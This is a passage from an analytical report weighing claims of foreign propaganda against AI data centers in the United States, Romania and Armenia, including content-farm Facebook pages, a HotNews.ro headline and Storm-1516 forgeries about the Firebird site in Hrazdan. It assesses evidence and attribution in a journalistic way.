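The third layer is the one ordinary Americans are most likely to have seen. Facebook pages with names like "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana" shared AI-generated pictures attacking data centers, which then appeared on Threads and Instagram. The pages' operators are anonymous and, according to Alethea, work from Bangladesh. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* identified two more pages, "Kansas Life" and "Indiana Life", the latter with 44,000 followers.

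The technology news site 404 Media had described the wider business on June 1, more than a month before Alethea's study. It found hundreds of pages named after American states, many with versions of the same picture of a huge field where a farmer has supposedly mown a message about not giving up an inch of land to a data center. One commenter remarked that, according to Facebook, every farmer in every state had done this. In the Michigan version, a lake surrounds the field and a water tower has "Michigan" written on it. The message in the Kentucky version also mentions bluegrass, bourbon and horses.

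Some of the posts were based on real news. A Kentucky woman named Delsia Bare and her mother turned down $26 million for farmland that a developer wanted for a data center. A post on a page for University of Alabama football fans placed the women in Alabama, got the acreage wrong and praised their "Alabama pride". That post had 56 likes and five shares when 404 Media looked, but many of the images 404 Media found had thousands of likes.

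Advertising money explains this well. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* described how Facebook itself paid people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-generated posts, which they learned to make from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. Page owners can earn more from American readers than from most others, and in 2026 Americans of both parties reliably clicked on posts about data centers. A football fan page that suddenly starts posting about farmland in Kentucky makes more sense as a business than as propaganda.

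Facebook pages that posted AI-generated outrage about British energy policy are a close parallel. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) found that one of the pages had appeared on screen in a YouTube tutorial about making money on Facebook. The instructor, Geeth Sooriyapura, denied running the pages, but he teaches his students to choose countries where Facebook audiences are profitable, and the pages used many of his methods. Profit is enough to explain why a Sri Lankan page would post about British energy bills, even without a hostile government's involvement.

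No one has published evidence that ties the Bangladeshi pages to a state. In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, analysts at the research company Graphika said the pages may exist only to make money. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1582*, an entry in a public catalog of harms involving AI, describes them as offshore engagement farming. 404 Media wrote to several pages and to an email address that many of them shared, got no answer, and concluded that it was impossible to know exactly who was behind them. A government could hire the people who run such pages, since China and Russia both use contractors. Payment records or instructions would show that this had happened, and a page that kept attacking data centers long after its readers had lost interest might show it too.

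Industry groups told Axios that China, its proxies and countries in its sphere of influence were driving a barrage of posts, but admitted they could not say how many. Their examples included accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland. The Polish account drew on a real prediction about who would pay for data centers, made by Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock. An account's location is poor evidence of who pays its owner, and Poland is an unlikely base for Chinese proxies.

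Alethea also found a cluster of TikTok accounts posting almost identical "breaking news" videos about the backlash, with dramatic thumbnails and a machine voice. It recognized the template from content farms that cover finance and sports. Alethea argues that one such video probably changes no minds but that a hundred shown in the same zip code can, though it offers no evidence that they do. It doesn't say how many accounts there are or where their owners live. The near-identical scripts suggest that the accounts have a common owner or use the same tool, and in that sense they may well be coordinated, but a spammer would also coordinate accounts to earn more from advertising.

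In its advice to clients, Alethea rightly distinguishes "financially motivated slop" from "geopolitically motivated state media". It nearly drops this distinction in the August summary, where it writes that foreign state actors found the grievance, added their own messages and then "let AI-generated content farms scale it". A reader would naturally conclude that Moscow or Beijing had some say in what "Life in Oklahoma" posted.

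One of Alethea's examples came from an American candidate for state office, who posted an AI-generated attack on data centers in the style of a Lego film, as Iran had done in its wartime propaganda. Alethea worries that foreign propaganda and domestic politics are starting to look alike. They may be, but an American politician who copies a popular video format is still taking part in domestic politics.

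### The company's interest and the Times article

Alethea sells the service that its study recommends. The study ends with advice for security and communications chiefs and then a list of the company's services, including monitoring, help getting accounts taken down and communications advice. When NBC News later cited the research in a story about data center developers, Alethea wrote another promotional post about the mention.

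This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Richards, the study's most thorough critic, found no factual errors in it. The sales interest shows in the framing. Alethea warns that, "left unchecked", the foreign activity adds up to stalled permits and projects too toxic to finish. It contradicts itself in the same paragraph, saying both that it sees "early signatures" of the foreign playbook and that data centers are the first industry where the playbook has "fully played out". In its August version, Alethea also credits local action for the projects that communities have already blocked or delayed.

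The Times gave the study a far larger audience. Roth notes that the newspaper's story, "Foreign Actors Aim to Exploit Divide on A.I.," was the top headline of the July 10 print edition. The newspaper published the count, put Alethea's material beside the ChatGPT comic strips, and interviewed people who had not worked on the study. One of them, Jessica Brandt, who served in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under President Biden, said that foreign actors were exploiting the American debate over AI and had not manufactured it. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which had earlier accused China of helping to drive the opposition, also acknowledged that part of the opposition was organic.

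McKenzie Sadeghi, an analyst at Alethea, told the Times that the subject suits people who want to manipulate an audience because it is a local issue in all 50 states and constantly in the news. It also fits grievances that Americans already have, including hostility to China and the feeling that someone is selling off the country. If some Americans oppose data centers partly because they distrust China, then Chinese propagandists are helping a movement that draws support from dislike of their own government.

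The Times wrote that the propaganda's impact on public opinion "remains to be seen", but Roth observes that most of the people the paper quoted saw an imminent threat. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had told Fox Business that some of the propaganda was "being effective". Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". A month before the article, Darren Linvill of Clemson told NPR that his group had searched for a coordinated Chinese effort and had not "found much".

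By mid-2025, according to Masley, local opposition had already blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of data center projects. Alethea's study period began about six months later, so the material it covers cannot have started that opposition, though it could have hardened opinion afterward. Masley cites polls by the climate news site Heatmap in which registered voters were evenly split on a nearby data center in August 2025, and 71 percent were opposed by the following May. Attributing any of that change to state media would require evidence that American voters saw the articles, and Alethea gives no audience figures for RT, China Daily or the Iranian agencies. The only audience figures available, the 44,000 followers and the thousands of likes, are for the Facebook pages that nobody has connected to a government.

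## Romania and the HotNews.ro report

Romania entered the story on the evening of July 10, 2026, when HotNews.ro published its article about the Times investigation.

### The headline and the web address

Ionescu's HotNews headline says that China and Russia have started a campaign of anti-AI hatred in the United States and that "similar propaganda is under way in Romania too". It doesn't say who is behind the Romanian propaganda, though most readers would assume that China and Russia are.

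The summary accompanying the headline describes concern in Washington that China, Russia and Iran are using state media to inflame the American debate over AI data centers. HotNews tagged the article "data centers" and "USA", with no tag for Romania. The summary is much milder than the headline, which refers to hatred of AI rather than a debate over data centers. Alethea's count of about four state media mentions a day suggests that the summary is more accurate.

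The article's web address contains a different claim about Romania. News sites usually generate an article's address from its first headline, and HotNews edited this page half an hour after publishing it, so the address probably preserves an earlier version. According to the address, the Times discovered the American campaign, and AI infrastructure in Romania is only beginning but campaigns "generated with artificial intelligence" have already appeared there. If an editor later replaced that phrase with "similar", the edit turned a remark about how people make propaganda into a claim about what the propaganda attacks.

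Even the address is ambiguous, because its "but" could mean either that campaigns against Romania's AI infrastructure began before there was much to attack, or that Romania has little AI hardware so far but plenty of AI-made propaganda. The second seems more likely, since there are several known examples of AI-made propaganda in Romania but none of a campaign there against AI.

This section draws only on the article's headline, summary, tags and web address. They give no example of the Romanian propaganda and don't attribute it to a government, though the body of the article may do both. No other Romanian outlet appears to have repeated the claim, but this is weak evidence against it, since other newsrooms could easily overlook a remark about Romania in a story about the United States.

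### How the story grew in a month

HotNews had covered an earlier part of the story on June 11, the day after OpenAI published its findings. Jucan (2026), in *ChatGPT, folosit în operațiuni de propagandă ale Chinei în Occident* ("ChatGPT, used in Chinese propaganda operations in the West"), reported that Chinese propagandists had tried to use ChatGPT to stir up opposition to President Trump's tariffs and to interfere in other debates. The headline, summary and tags mention China, OpenAI, Trump and the tariffs, but not Russia, Iran or Romania.

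Twenty-nine days later, HotNews described a campaign by China and Russia, with Iran mentioned in the summary and Romania named as a further target. The Times and Alethea had added Russia and Iran to OpenAI's findings, based largely on openly published state media articles. HotNews itself seems to have added Romania, since the opening of the Times article, as Slashdot reproduces it, concerns only the American dispute. A reader of both HotNews articles could easily mistake these additions for evidence that investigators had watched one operation spread.

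### Romanian propaganda made with AI

If HotNews meant campaigns made with AI, there were existing examples. In July 2025, Romania's Interior Ministry warned of a disinformation campaign that used deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) to claim that the country was about to enter a war. Spotmedia's *Romania is NOT going to war* covers the warning, and its title is the ministry's message.

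Another example comes from the campaign for Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. Most Moldovans speak Romanian, so videos made for one country can easily reach the other. EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* describes how Context.ro, a Romanian investigative outlet, found about 100 accounts and 2,000 videos. The outlet started with 215 accounts that other researchers had identified, then used its own software to find clips with the same message, such as the claim that the European Union was ruining Moldova's economy.

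The people behind these campaigns used AI to frighten viewers about war or poverty, not to turn anyone against AI.

### Looking for propaganda against AI

Pravda Romania is the most likely place to find the propaganda mentioned in HotNews's headline. It is the Romanian branch of Portal Kombat, the network behind the "Data Centers against Humanity" message.

Funky Citizens (2026), a Romanian civic group, studied disinformation about the NATO summit in Ankara by examining Pravda Romania's articles from June 29 to July 9, the day before HotNews published its report. It compared them with articles from a reference period, May 14 to June 12. The network normally published 6 to 14 posts a day about NATO. The number rose to 27 on July 6, 31 on the first day of the summit and 68 on the last, nearly five times the usual maximum.

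The study shows that the network was active in Romanian that week and reacted quickly to the news. It can't show whether the sites also ran articles attacking data centers, because the researchers were counting something else. Anyone with an archive of the sites could find out by searching it for *centre de date* (Romanian for "data centers") and checking where the articles came from. Nobody appears to have published such a search.

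Romania also has its own content farms. *An inauthentic network of Facebook assets links to fringe news outlets* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes 45 coordinated Facebook pages with more than 17.5 million followers combined. That is close to Romania's population, though many people probably follow several of the pages. The operators attract readers with nostalgia and lifestyle posts, often copy headlines from legitimate news sources, and use shortened links to send people to fringe websites. Their business is much like the one behind "Life in Oklahoma", and they would have the same reason to post about data centers if Romanians started clicking on the subject.

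Romania Insider's *Majority of fake news on Romanian TikTok generated by only 10 accounts* (2026) reports that a study presented in May 2026 found that ten accounts drew 76 percent of the engagement with disinformation on Romanian TikTok. A campaign against AI could therefore succeed with few accounts, but it would also be fairly easy to notice because researchers already know which accounts to watch.

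In September, the Romanian fact-checking site Veridica reported that Russia's latest disinformation campaigns targeted NATO and the United States. Its article *Rușii încearcă, din nou, să influențeze alegerile din SUA* describes a series of fake videos in which Hollywood actors insult the Democratic Party before the midterm elections. The makers cloned voices with AI and took some of the footage from Cameo, a service that sells personalized celebrity greetings. This propaganda was again made with AI but was about another subject.

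### Chinese media praise AI in central Europe

No comparable study covers what Chinese state media tell Romanians about AI, but one covers four nearby countries. *Situation report* (2025), by CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, examined social media posts about China and AI in Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia between December 2024 and May 2025, when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became famous.

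Chinese outlets and embassies were enthusiastic about AI. In Czechia, they showed it being used to plan city tours, help in classrooms and improve farming. China Radio International's most popular Polish Facebook post featured an AI-powered canteen in Shanghai. The outlets criticized American attempts to keep advanced technology from China, and the Polish service also warned against "excessive regulation". An openly pro-Russian Telegram channel in Hungary published 18 posts on the subject, most of them praising China and describing the decline of the West.

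European politicians and fringe accounts often added that Europe was falling behind. A popular joke contrasted American and Chinese AI with the EU's rules on attached bottle caps. The claim that Europe is behind supports building more data centers there, which is almost the opposite of the message HotNews reported.

Much of the Chinese material in Hungary reached few people. One Facebook page connected to China Radio International published 47 posts, which received 325 interactions in total, about seven per post. The most popular post on CGTN's Hungarian page received 30. Czech audiences were more receptive to at least one item, a video about everyday uses of DeepSeek with more than two million views.

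CEIAS's findings don't rule out a later Chinese campaign against data centers in the region. The study ended more than a year before the HotNews article. Its researchers searched for words such as "China", "AI" and "DeepSeek", so they would probably have missed a post that complained about an American company's data center without mentioning China. Chinese outlets can also praise AI at home while attacking American data centers, as they did in Alethea's examples. Still, the study is evidence against assuming that Chinese propaganda in eastern Europe is hostile to AI in general.

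### What there was to oppose in Romania

HotNews was right that Romania's AI infrastructure was at an early stage. The most ambitious plan was the Black Sea AI Gigafactory, a proposed computing center with more than 100,000 specialized chips for training and running AI models. The government sent the European Commission a letter of intent in June 2025. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *Romania preparing to build giant AI hub data centers* (2026), the first part would be at the Cernavodă nuclear power plant and the second at Doicești, where the government wants to build small modular reactors. The project would cost up to €5 billion and need 1.5 gigawatts of electricity.

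That demand could easily cause a dispute. Dumitrescu reports in *Romania readies to power Black Sea AI Gigafactory project* that, under a government plan, the project could use more than 80 percent of the capacity of Romania's planned reactors. Two new units at Cernavodă would provide 1,400 megawatts and the Doicești reactors 462, for a total of 1,862. The project's 1,500 megawatts would be about 81 percent of that. Romanians who had hoped the new reactors would lower household bills might well object even without encouragement from Moscow.

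Romania Insider's *Romania looking for consortium leader for Black Sea AI Gigafactory project* (2026) reports that the energy minister, Bogdan Ivan, discussed the project with Eric Trump, the American president's son, at Davos early in 2026. Ivan claimed that the Trump Organization could develop the region's largest AI factory in Romania. By June, companies from eight countries had expressed interest in the gigafactory.

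The Romanian government then failed to commit any money. On July 30, the EU opened a competition for up to seven gigafactories, in which participating governments must at least match the EU's contribution. *Black Sea AI Gigafactory remains without European funding* (Marinescu, 2026) found that Romania was not on the official list of contributing states. Eighteen of the EU's 27 governments had pledged something. For a project as large as Romania's, the government would have had to pledge up to €200 million for the first phase, alone or with partners, though many governments would not start paying until 2028.

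The day after the competition opened, DCNews' *România intră în cursa gigafabricilor AI lansată de UE* (2026) had listed Romania among the states that submitted a project. Both reports could be right if DCNews meant the 2025 letter of intent, which didn't commit the government to paying anything. Romania could also still revive its bid. The original deadline was November 12, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the official notice from the EU's supercomputing body, now lists deadlines of December 3, 2026 and February 4, 2027. The later deadlines would help Romania only if it joins the list of contributors or has joined since September.

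Marinescu blames political disputes in Bucharest for the missing pledge and does not mention public opposition to the project. By this account, domestic politics was already hindering Romania's largest AI project that summer, so a foreign government that wanted to stop it would have had little need to intervene.

The RO AI Factory has a similar name but is much smaller. It is a supercomputing center with support services for researchers, public institutions and companies, especially small ones. It is one of 19 "AI factories" in the EU. According to Outsourcing Today's *RO AI Factory project started its implementation*, a national informatics institute in Bucharest will host it and expects it to be running by the end of 2027. Work began around the start of September 2026, almost two months after HotNews reported the propaganda.

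*DriverAI Plans 80 MW "Quantum AI" Data Center in Cluj, Romania* (Bavto, 2026) describes a private American company's proposal for a 20-hectare site in Luna, a rural commune in Transylvania. The company, DriverAI, makes shopping technology and lists no experience with data centers. The president of the Romanian Senate, Mircea Abrudean, announced the project and called any American investment in the country "an investment in our security".

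A more credible project is already partly in operation. The data center company ClusterPower has about 10 megawatts of capacity at its Mischii campus near Craiova, in the southwest. It plans to expand the campus to 512 megawatts by early 2029, with gas-fired generators on site. With an investment partner, it wants to develop 800 megawatts across two locations.

There are no known reports of protests or organized local opposition at Cernavodă, Doicești, Luna or Mischii. Some disputes may have gone unreported, particularly in small communes, and the plans could still provoke them. The China-linked accounts in the United States repeated a complaint that residents were already making about their bills. Romania had no comparable local movement to amplify in July 2026, so a propagandist would have had to use the American arguments or invent others.

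### Russian operations around Romania

Romanians had good reason to take a warning about foreign propaganda seriously. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election after a large TikTok campaign. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6, two days before the runoff. The president had declassified intelligence documents that described coordinated promotion of Georgescu and Russian hybrid attacks on Romania, but they contained little proof that Moscow ran the TikTok campaign. That campaign promoted a candidate and was not about AI.

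The link to Russia is much clearer in a case that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed in September 2026. Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* (2026) reports that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Romanian-language news, opinion polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. Sputnik Moldova and the state news agency RIA Novosti then published them. One of the polls, from Bucharest, was about Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian communist dictator overthrown in 1989.

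Anthropic found four accounts that different operators used much like an editorial desk for Russian state media. The operation also amplified fabricated and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the 2025 parliamentary election. Because state outlets published the material, its connection to Russia is far easier to establish than that of an anonymous TikTok account, although only Anthropic can see the prompts.

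The former editor used AI to write about Ceaușescu and Moldovan politics, so AI wasn't the subject in this case either. The operators rewrote material from Romanian sources for people who read Russian, which is the opposite direction from the propaganda in HotNews's headline.

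## Armenia and the fabricated stories about the Firebird data center

The only known case of a Russian operation inventing stories about a particular data center comes from Armenia. From late June to early July 2026, the operation, called Storm-1516, spread a false earthquake warning, a false report about the power supply and a forged threat from Iran's military, all about a site in the town of Hrazdan. The fullest account is *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026) by Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company that calls the operation CopyCop.

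### The project at Hrazdan

Firebird, a San Francisco startup with founders of Armenian origin, owns the data center. It announced the project in June 2025 with the Armenian government, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the company Team Group, according to ARKA Telecom's *Firebird AI's AI factory opens in Hrazdan*. The American cloud company CoreWeave invested in Firebird in 2026, and the AI search company Perplexity became one of its first customers.

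Most of the computing power is for foreign companies. Firebird plans to set aside a fifth of it for researchers, startups and government bodies in Armenia, according to PAN.am's *Bloomberg*, an Armenian summary of a Bloomberg article. The site covers 200,000 square meters, or about 50 acres, according to the Armenian Ministry of High-Tech Industry's *Armenia as a Global AI Hub*. Recorded Future gives the area as 200,000 square miles, which is about 17 times the area of Armenia.

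Articles about Firebird give its cost as $500 million, $4 billion or $5 billion. The first phase, with just over 6,000 NVIDIA chips, cost about $500 million. US Vice President JD Vance announced a second phase in February 2026 while visiting Yerevan, the Armenian capital. It would bring the total to about $4 billion, most of which was still only planned when the false stories appeared. The title of the official statement, Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*, suggests how closely Washington associated itself with the plan. The $5 billion figure comes from the fake earthquake article and matches neither announced phase, though fact-checkers repeated it when describing the article.

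The project depends on American permission because the United States restricts exports of advanced NVIDIA chips. Firebird obtained its license in November 2025, according to *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026). People involved in the peace talks between Armenia and Azerbaijan told Bloomberg that President Trump's team had promised to allow chip exports to advance the negotiations.

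Russia was losing influence in Armenia at the time. Armenia is a former Soviet republic that long relied on Russia for security and energy, and it still belongs to a Russian-led trade bloc, the Eurasian Economic Union. Russia did not come to Armenia's defense in the 2020 war with Azerbaijan. Sadek's *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* describes this as a major reason why Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan has turned toward the United States and the European Union. Armenia froze its participation in Russia's military alliance, the CSTO, in February 2024, and its parliament later passed a law to start the process of joining the EU.

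President Vladimir Putin responded by suggesting that Armenia risked a "Ukraine scenario" if it kept moving closer to Brussels, according to *Noise Without Effect*, a study by Marinier and Châtelet (2026) for the research group CheckFirst. The Kremlin also signaled that Armenia would keep its cheap Russian gas only if it stayed in Russia's regional organizations. A multibillion-dollar investment gives American companies and officials a lasting interest in Armenia, though one data center will not decide which side the country is on.

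### An earthquake within 35 days

On June 21, 2026, someone registered the domain tech-crunch.org, an imitation of the technology news site TechCrunch. Three days later, a video with TechCrunch's logo began to circulate on X, and the fake site carried a matching article. According to the article, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake would strike Kotayk Province, which includes Hrazdan, within 35 days. The forgers attributed this forecast to Armenia's seismic service and claimed that the US Geological Survey had confirmed it.

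The forgers copied TechCrunch's navigation menu and linked it to the real site, so readers who clicked it would land on genuine pages. They also faked a clip of Armen Der Kiureghian, a respected Armenian earthquake engineer, in which he doubted that the data center's first phase would open on July 5 as planned. The story mentioned the real 1988 Spitak earthquake, which killed about 25,000 people in northern Armenia, and the video included real pictures of unrelated events.

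The Armenian news site Factor.am checked the story, and PanARMENIAN.Net summarized its findings in *False quake warning targets Armenia AI project*. The seismic service's director, Sos Margaryan, said that his agency had not issued the warning and could not have done so, which meant there was no warning for the US Geological Survey to confirm. Factor.am found no authentic version of the Der Kiureghian clip and concluded that the voice was AI-generated.

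The 35-day deadline was itself suspicious, since seismologists can't predict the date and magnitude of an earthquake. Armenia does have a serious earthquake risk, and a reporter could reasonably ask how well the building would withstand an earthquake, but the fake article contained no engineering assessment.

An X account called Truth_Teller, with more than 166,000 followers, shared the video. It is probably the account that Recorded Future lists as @Truthtellerftm, one of a few known Storm-1516 amplifiers that spread the story. Recorded Future gives no view count but describes the audience as small.

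### A power shortage under a real reporter's name

A fake article attributed to the technology site Gizmodo followed on June 30. It appeared on gizmodo.cc, a domain four days old, with a headline suggesting that the data center could become Armenia's "Biggest Mistake". This time the forgers used the correct costs, $500 million invested and $4 billion planned. They argued that Armenia's old and unreliable power system put the money at risk. In a video version, they warned that outages, weak transmission lines and too little backup capacity could leave investors with heavy losses.

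The forgers named Webb Wright, a real Gizmodo reporter who covers AI, as the author. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found that Wright's name linked to a different Gizmodo writer, Justin Caffier. Malashenko (2026), in *Gizmodo Did NOT Publish Article About $4 Billion Firebird Datacenter In Armenia*, adds that Wright's recent work did not include the story. The fake article had no interviews, links to outside sources or response from Firebird.

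This proves that Gizmodo did not publish the article, but it leaves open whether Armenia can power the data center, a fair question that Armenians have also asked. Epress.am, an Armenian website critical of the project, estimated that a 100-megawatt first phase would use 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year if it always ran at full power. The building that Firebird opened needs about 15 megawatts, or 131 gigawatt-hours a year on the same assumption. But Firebird plans to reach 300 megawatts by the end of 2027, which would raise the figure to 2,628 gigawatt-hours. The forgers used a false name to raise a real weakness, much as the China-linked accounts did with American electricity prices.

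Recorded Future found that four accounts it frequently tracks, including @Truthtellerftm and @SprinterPress, spread the video. It published no view count for this story either.

### A threat in Iran's name

The third fabrication, a video made to look like a message from Iran's military, began to spread on July 7. It showed Iranian weapons and threatened the Firebird site, justifying the threat by claiming that the United States had broken a ceasefire and that the data center supplied "target acquisition data for American aggression". There was no imitation news site this time.

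The video had more than 1.6 million views across several accounts, including over 1.4 million on a single post by @SprinterPress. Its subject is a more likely explanation for the increase since June than growth in the campaign's audience, which is Recorded Future's interpretation. @SprinterPress had also shared the Gizmodo video a week earlier, but that post did not get a comparable number of views. American and Iranian forces had recently been fighting despite an April ceasefire, and fake war videos were very popular at the time. The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Iranian soldiers launching rocket at US military helicopter* (2026) covers an AI-generated clip that received 4.9 million views. Many people who saw the Firebird threat were probably interested in a possible Iranian attack and had never heard of the data center.

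X's view counts also include people who merely scroll past a post, so the number who watched and believed the video must be smaller.

The video was harder to debunk than the articles because there was no cloned website for fact-checkers to inspect or named expert for them to call. Recorded Future calls the message fabricated but doesn't explain how it ruled out an Iranian source. No one seems to have published a fact-check devoted to the video. Alethea used the Armenian case in its study two days after the video began to spread, but described only the two fake articles.

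### The evidence for Storm-1516

Recorded Future judges that Storm-1516 was very likely behind the campaign, but its evidence is much stronger for the earthquake story than for the others.

Its analysts used hashes, short codes that are the same for identical files, to compare the stylesheet of tech-crunch.org, which sets the site's fonts, colors and layout, with those of earlier fakes. This linked the site to imitations of Haaretz, Euronews and Politico that Recorded Future had already traced to the operation. Unrelated people can use the same ready-made design, so the link isn't proof, but other researchers reached the same conclusion. The Gnida Project, an independent group that tracks Storm-1516, separately attributed the earthquake video to it. Factor.am also suggested Storm-1516, though it first noted that the story had spread in a way that resembled another Russian network, Matryoshka.

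Recorded Future's evidence on gizmodo.cc consists of the companies that registered and hosted the domain, Namecheap and Hostinger, and the accounts that spread the video. Both companies have millions of customers, so the accounts are better evidence. One of the accounts, @DangerousThinkg, had promoted 26 of the 45 earlier campaigns against Armenia examined in DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*, a July 2026 study of Storm-1516.

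The case for the Iranian video seems to rest entirely on who shared it. @SprinterPress had promoted the Gizmodo forgery, and Marinier and Châtelet had seen another of the accounts, @RoaaWarStudies, posting Storm-1516 material before the Armenian election. But DFRLab concludes with moderate confidence that some of these accounts are paid for posts about Armenia. One pro-Trump user said that a pro-Kremlin activist paid $100 per post, and France's Viginum has reported that Storm-1516's operators pay accounts directly. People who take money from one propagandist may well take it from another, or post whatever attracts attention.

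@SprinterPress is a particular reason for caution about who made the Firebird video. In April, according to United24 Media, an account linked to Sprinter Press shared a fabricated video about Iranian strikes on "Ukrainian intelligence hubs", which researchers attributed to pro-Iranian propaganda channels. Storm-1516 may well have made the Firebird video too, since the video attacks the same project and appeared within two weeks of the other forgeries. But this attribution is the least certain of the three, and the video accounts for nearly all of the campaign's known audience.

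### How Storm-1516 is connected to the Russian state

Researchers use the names Storm-1516 and CopyCop differently. Recorded Future treats them as one operation. Viginum, whose account DFRLab follows, uses CopyCop for a network of websites run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer. On that view, CopyCop publishes material for several Russian operations, including Storm-1516, one of its main customers. The distinction hardly affects who benefits from the Firebird stories, but it could matter for establishing who wrote them.

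Several governments and companies have connected Storm-1516 to Russia. Microsoft describes it as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" that Yevgeny Prigozhin financed. The US Treasury sanctioned a Russian organization called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for directing and subsidizing deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 American election. Viginum thinks the same center may produce and distribute Storm-1516's content.

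The most direct link to the state is a suspected officer of Unit 29155, part of Russian military intelligence. The Washington Post has reported accusations that this officer financed and coordinated the operation from the start. Viginum corroborated the officer's links to Storm-1516 but could not confirm direct involvement.

In May 2026, 55 of the operation's Armenian websites published the same article accusing Pashinyan of "economic terrorism". The article came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the Prigozhin group behind fondfbr.ru. DFRLab found that 15 of the sites had received the article's picture within 45 minutes of one another, which strongly suggests that one person or program was supplying them all.

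Some of the operators' mistakes also point to Russian speakers. Three other sites that DFRLab examined carried articles in fluent Armenian with stray Russian words. In one case, the Russian word for "headquarters" had a correct Armenian grammatical ending. A human writer would be unlikely to produce that, but an automated translation from Russian could.

This is strong evidence that Storm-1516 works for the Russian state or people close to it. Nobody has published an instruction, payment record or internal message about Firebird, so it remains unknown whether an official chose the target or the operators picked it themselves.

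### A year of stories about Pashinyan

The Firebird stories began 17 days after Armenia's parliamentary election of June 7, which Pashinyan's party won. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Armenia had been Storm-1516's most frequent target in the year to April 2026. The operation therefore already had accounts that regularly posted about the country.

DFRLab collected more than 1,650 posts on X from the 45 campaigns, which ran between June 2025 and June 2026. Most of the stories were meant to discredit Pashinyan or his government. According to different stories, the prime minister was giving away territory, accepting 250,000 refugees, banning a statue of Jesus or replacing ministers with LGBTQ activists. Another rumor was that Pashinyan's wife had an affair with a Muslim man. Shortly before the vote, a forged video showed Pashinyan hitting a child at a kindergarten. FIP.am's *Kremlin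 bot network shares new fake video* (2026) debunked it. In the original recording, Pashinyan hugs the crying child.

The Firebird stories were minor by the operation's own standards. DFRLab studied 15 of the campaigns more closely and found that their 475 posts drew 149.5 million views. That is about 10 million views per campaign, roughly six times as many as the Iranian video received and presumably far more than either fake article did. The 15 campaigns also received 175,781 likes, replies and other interactions, or about one for every 850 views.

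English posts made up 91 percent of the sample, and Armenian appeared in only two of the 15 campaigns. DFRLab concludes that the operation was mainly meant to change how outsiders saw Armenia. This seems right for X, but the operation also had many websites in Armenian.

Marinier and Châtelet found 56 of these sites and counted 37,370 articles on them between November 2025 and late May 2026. Only about 1,900 were distinct, and the other 94.9 percent were duplicates. One piece about the Armenian clergy appeared 837 times. The operators used a chatbot to rewrite articles from other outlets and evidently didn't read the results, because nine sites published a total of 109 copies of a refusal to rewrite a text. Another text, published 208 times, reported that some users couldn't open the Armenian news site 168.am.

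CheckFirst's study *Noise Without Effect* counted what the sites published but didn't measure who read it or whether it changed their votes, so it can't establish the lack of effect that its title claims. Sites filled with chatbot errors probably persuaded few Armenians, and Pashinyan won, but his victory doesn't show how many votes the campaign took from him. Other Russian networks were also working against him, so Storm-1516's separate effect can't be determined from the election result.

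False stories can also resurface in chatbot answers months later. In September, fact-checkers at the Armenian outlet CivilNet asked four chatbots whether famous artists had criticized Pashinyan, a claim that had circulated in fake videos of rock stars in March. The chatbots wrongly confirmed it in 11 of 24 answers, as Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) report in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the earthquake warning.

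### Whether AI was the target

Recorded Future presents the Firebird stories as part of a campaign against Armenia's turn to the West, and their content supports this. The earthquake risk in one story would apply to any factory in Hrazdan. The fake Gizmodo article was about a risky investment, and the forged Iranian message treated the site as an American military asset. Published descriptions of the three stories don't mention AI taking jobs, using up water or raising household bills.

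Storm-1516 had also attacked the Trump Route for International Peace and Prosperity, a project that has little to do with AI. The planned 43-kilometer road and rail link across southern Armenia would let traffic bypass Russia and Iran. In March 2026, Storm-1516's accounts falsely claimed that Armenia had given a Turkish company a 40-year concession there. The real agreement gives the United States development rights for up to 99 years. Turkey is a deeply sensitive subject in Armenia, so the choice of a Turkish company was almost certainly deliberate.

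An older fabrication was even closer to the Iranian video. DW describes a false story that American-backed laboratories were conducting secret military experiments on Armenian civilians. Researchers traced it to the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The forgers could use much the same story to present either an American laboratory or an American data center as a secret military site.

Some evidence supports the other reading. Recorded Future thinks the operators probably wanted to exploit the media attention that large AI investments attract. The operators chose two technology news brands and wrote in English, and an American who already disliked data centers might have taken the Gizmodo story as another reason to dislike them. Recorded Future had also not seen the operation attack two other big American agreements with Armenia, on nuclear power and critical minerals, so the operators may have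 had a reason for choosing the data center beyond its being a Western project.

Timing probably explains that. Firebird was about to open, which made a story about delays or danger urgent, while a decision on a new nuclear plant was years away. The election had just ended, so the operators needed a new subject.

Similar forgeries about data centers in countries where Russia has no such dispute with the government would be evidence of a wider campaign against AI, but neither Recorded Future nor Alethea reports any by Storm-1516. Although the stories are propaganda against an AI data center, Storm-1516 more likely attacked Firebird because it was American and in Armenia than because it runs AI.

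### The opening and the Russian claims that followed

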